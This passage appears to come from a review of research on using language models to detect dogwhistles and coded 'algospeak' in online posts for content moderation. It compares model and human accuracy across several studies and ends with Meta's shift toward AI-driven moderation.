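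The same researchers found that models had more trouble detecting dogwhistles when they weren't told which word to examine. On 100 sentences, GPT-4 could tell whether a dogwhistle was present 86.6% of the time when its prompt included examples, but it could define the dogwhistle only 67.0% of the time. Gemini did best at definitions, with 73.5%. Paid online workers scored 66.8% on detection and 47.3% on definitions. A list that includes meanings therefore helps the model judge a post as well as find it.

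Refusals can interfere with this work. In the opioid study, OpenAI's content filter blocked 267 of the "smack" tweets, though none was labelled as opioid-related. Carpenter and colleagues found that the filter mostly reacted to violent or sexual content. The problem may be worse for hate speech. Gemini's interface blocked some of the dogwhistle passages even after the researchers turned off its harassment and harm filters.

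A generated list can also be the starting point for a search. *The Imitation Game* (2025), a study of chat-based cybercrime, used a language model to suggest synonyms for its search terms, then used them to find channels on the messaging app Telegram. The researchers followed links from those channels to others and had ChatGPT check which ones were relevant. Following links partly compensates for gaps in the list, because it can lead to a channel that uses none of the listed words.

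*Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) used rules about wording to flag possibly misleading rhetoric in influencers' posts, then had GPT-4o-mini check the flagged posts. Of the 1,691 posts flagged, the model removed every label from 30.6% and changed the labels on another 30.8%. These figures don't show how often the model was right. The model also saw only the posts that the rules had flagged, so it couldn't catch what they missed.

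The first stage can be a small model instead of a list. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video moderation system in which a small, cheap model discards low-risk videos and a large one examines the rest. The researchers considered it "prohibitively expensive" to run the large model on hundreds of millions of new videos a day. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, reports that mid-sized models could handle most routine content at much lower cost than GPT-5. A small model can pick up relevant posts that contain no listed word, but it is harder to inspect and correct than a list.

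A team can check what its list misses by having a model read a random sample of the posts that don't match any term on it. Relevant posts may be very rare in such a sample. In the opioid study, GPT-4 correctly flagged 99 of about 268,000 tweets, so 100,000 similar tweets would yield about 37. That is too few for precise monitoring but enough to reveal common terms missing from the list.

### Recognising how a code is formed

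New code words often use old methods, such as swapping letters for digits or writing a word backwards. A guide to these methods may go out of date more slowly than a list of words. Firoozfar and colleagues developed such a guide, with 11 broad classes and 33 narrower types. The classes include changes to spelling, words that sound alike, emojis, metaphors and translation into another language. In their data, 14.8% of expressions belonged to more than one class.

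They tested the guide on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. TikTok is a good place to look because Carpenter and colleagues found far more algospeak there than on the other platforms they compared. Two people labelled every post and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. They marked coded language before deciding which class it belonged to, so an expression didn't have to fit the guide to count.

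The researchers then asked three models to find the coded language, with and without the guide in the prompt. The table shows how often the models correctly decided whether a post contained coded language and how well they picked out the coded words.

| Model | Guide in prompt | Accuracy on posts | Precision on coded words | Recall on coded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 78.5% | 79.1% | 48.3% |
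| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 84.3% | 70.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 83.2% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | No | 79.8% | 68.3% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | 82.8% | 71.3% | 58.9% |

The guide helped GPT-5.4 most and Claude least. It raised recall for all three models but lowered precision for two of them. Two of the four older classifications that the researchers tried as guides made GPT-5.4 less accurate than no guide at all. The biggest gain was for codes based on a fixed rule, such as replacing letters with their positions in the alphabet. The guide raised the share of posts containing these codes that GPT-5.4 detected from 59% to 95%, though there were only 63 such posts.

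The guide also raised accuracy on 800 Chinese reviews from the dataset behind *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, although the guide hadn't been adapted to Chinese. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 70.0%, and Claude's from 71.9% to 80.7%. Even so, GPT-5.4 found only 36% of the coded expressions in these reviews.

About 45% of the English posts contained coded language, partly because the researchers had selected some of them using a list of likely terms. Precision would be lower on an ordinary feed, where coded posts are rarer. Because the guide doesn't identify harmful intent, Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using it only for initial screening.

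### When the surrounding messages aren't enough

In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), Okatsu, Takada and colleagues studied messages that are hard to understand even in context. They chose 100 such messages from 1.28 million collected from Discord servers related to cybercrime and other harmful activity. In 73 of the 100, a term had a meaning that Wiktionary didn't list.

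Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each message meant. They first saw only the message, then the 20 messages before and after it. Finally, they could read the channel's whole history, search the web and consult a language model. They discussed their answers and agreed on a reference interpretation, which a security expert reviewed. Three other students compared each attempt with the reference. Two open-weight models from OpenAI interpreted the same messages, without the channel history or web search.

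| Reader | Information available | Match | Partial match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, average | Message only | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
| Students, average | Nearby messages | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| Students, average | Full history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Message only | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Nearby messages | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Message only | 37 | 31 | 32 |
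| GPT-OSS-120B | Nearby messages | 58 | 23 | 19 |

With the same nearby messages, the larger model matched the reference about 11 times as often as the students, probably because it knew more internet slang. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the students worked in Japanese on mostly English slang and weren't members of these communities. They had also used a language model when preparing the reference, which could have brought the reference closer to the models' answers. The students scored high with outside sources partly because they had written the reference together.

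The models often made mistakes by giving coded phrases a sensible literal reading. In one case, a model interpreted a coded reference to child sexual abuse material as being about food. In another, a model interpreted an abbreviation for an Australian department store as related to discounts. The models handled disguised spellings better. Channels could also carry several conversations at once, so some nearby messages were unrelated to the message in question.

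A list with definitions could supply some of the missing knowledge, provided it came from the community. A list generated by the same model probably wouldn't, because the model can't add a meaning it never learned. Real posts can also help, and de Kock and colleagues found that they helped a model define terms from an incel forum. But when the model had to decide whether a word was in-group language, examples generally raised recall and lowered precision. Clearer instructions, including the forum's name and ideology, raised the best model's F1 score by about ten points.

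De Kock and colleagues also further trained a smaller model on millions of unlabelled forum posts before teaching it to detect radical content. The extra training raised its macro-F1 scores on two tasks by 3.6 and 5.2 points. Here the community's own text partly replaces a list, without anyone having to extract and define the terms.

### What Meta is doing

Platforms are starting to rely on models for this work. Meta (2026) announced plans to introduce more advanced AI enforcement systems across its apps over several years, and said they could adapt to changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. It said the systems were suited to policing drug sales because sellers keep changing tactics. In early tests, they caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gave no comparable figures for slang or drug sales, and didn't say whether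 the systems still use word lists.

Meta said people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) later reported that the company was speeding up the change and sending more human review requests to language models by the end of the year. In July, Constantin reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that the AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI.
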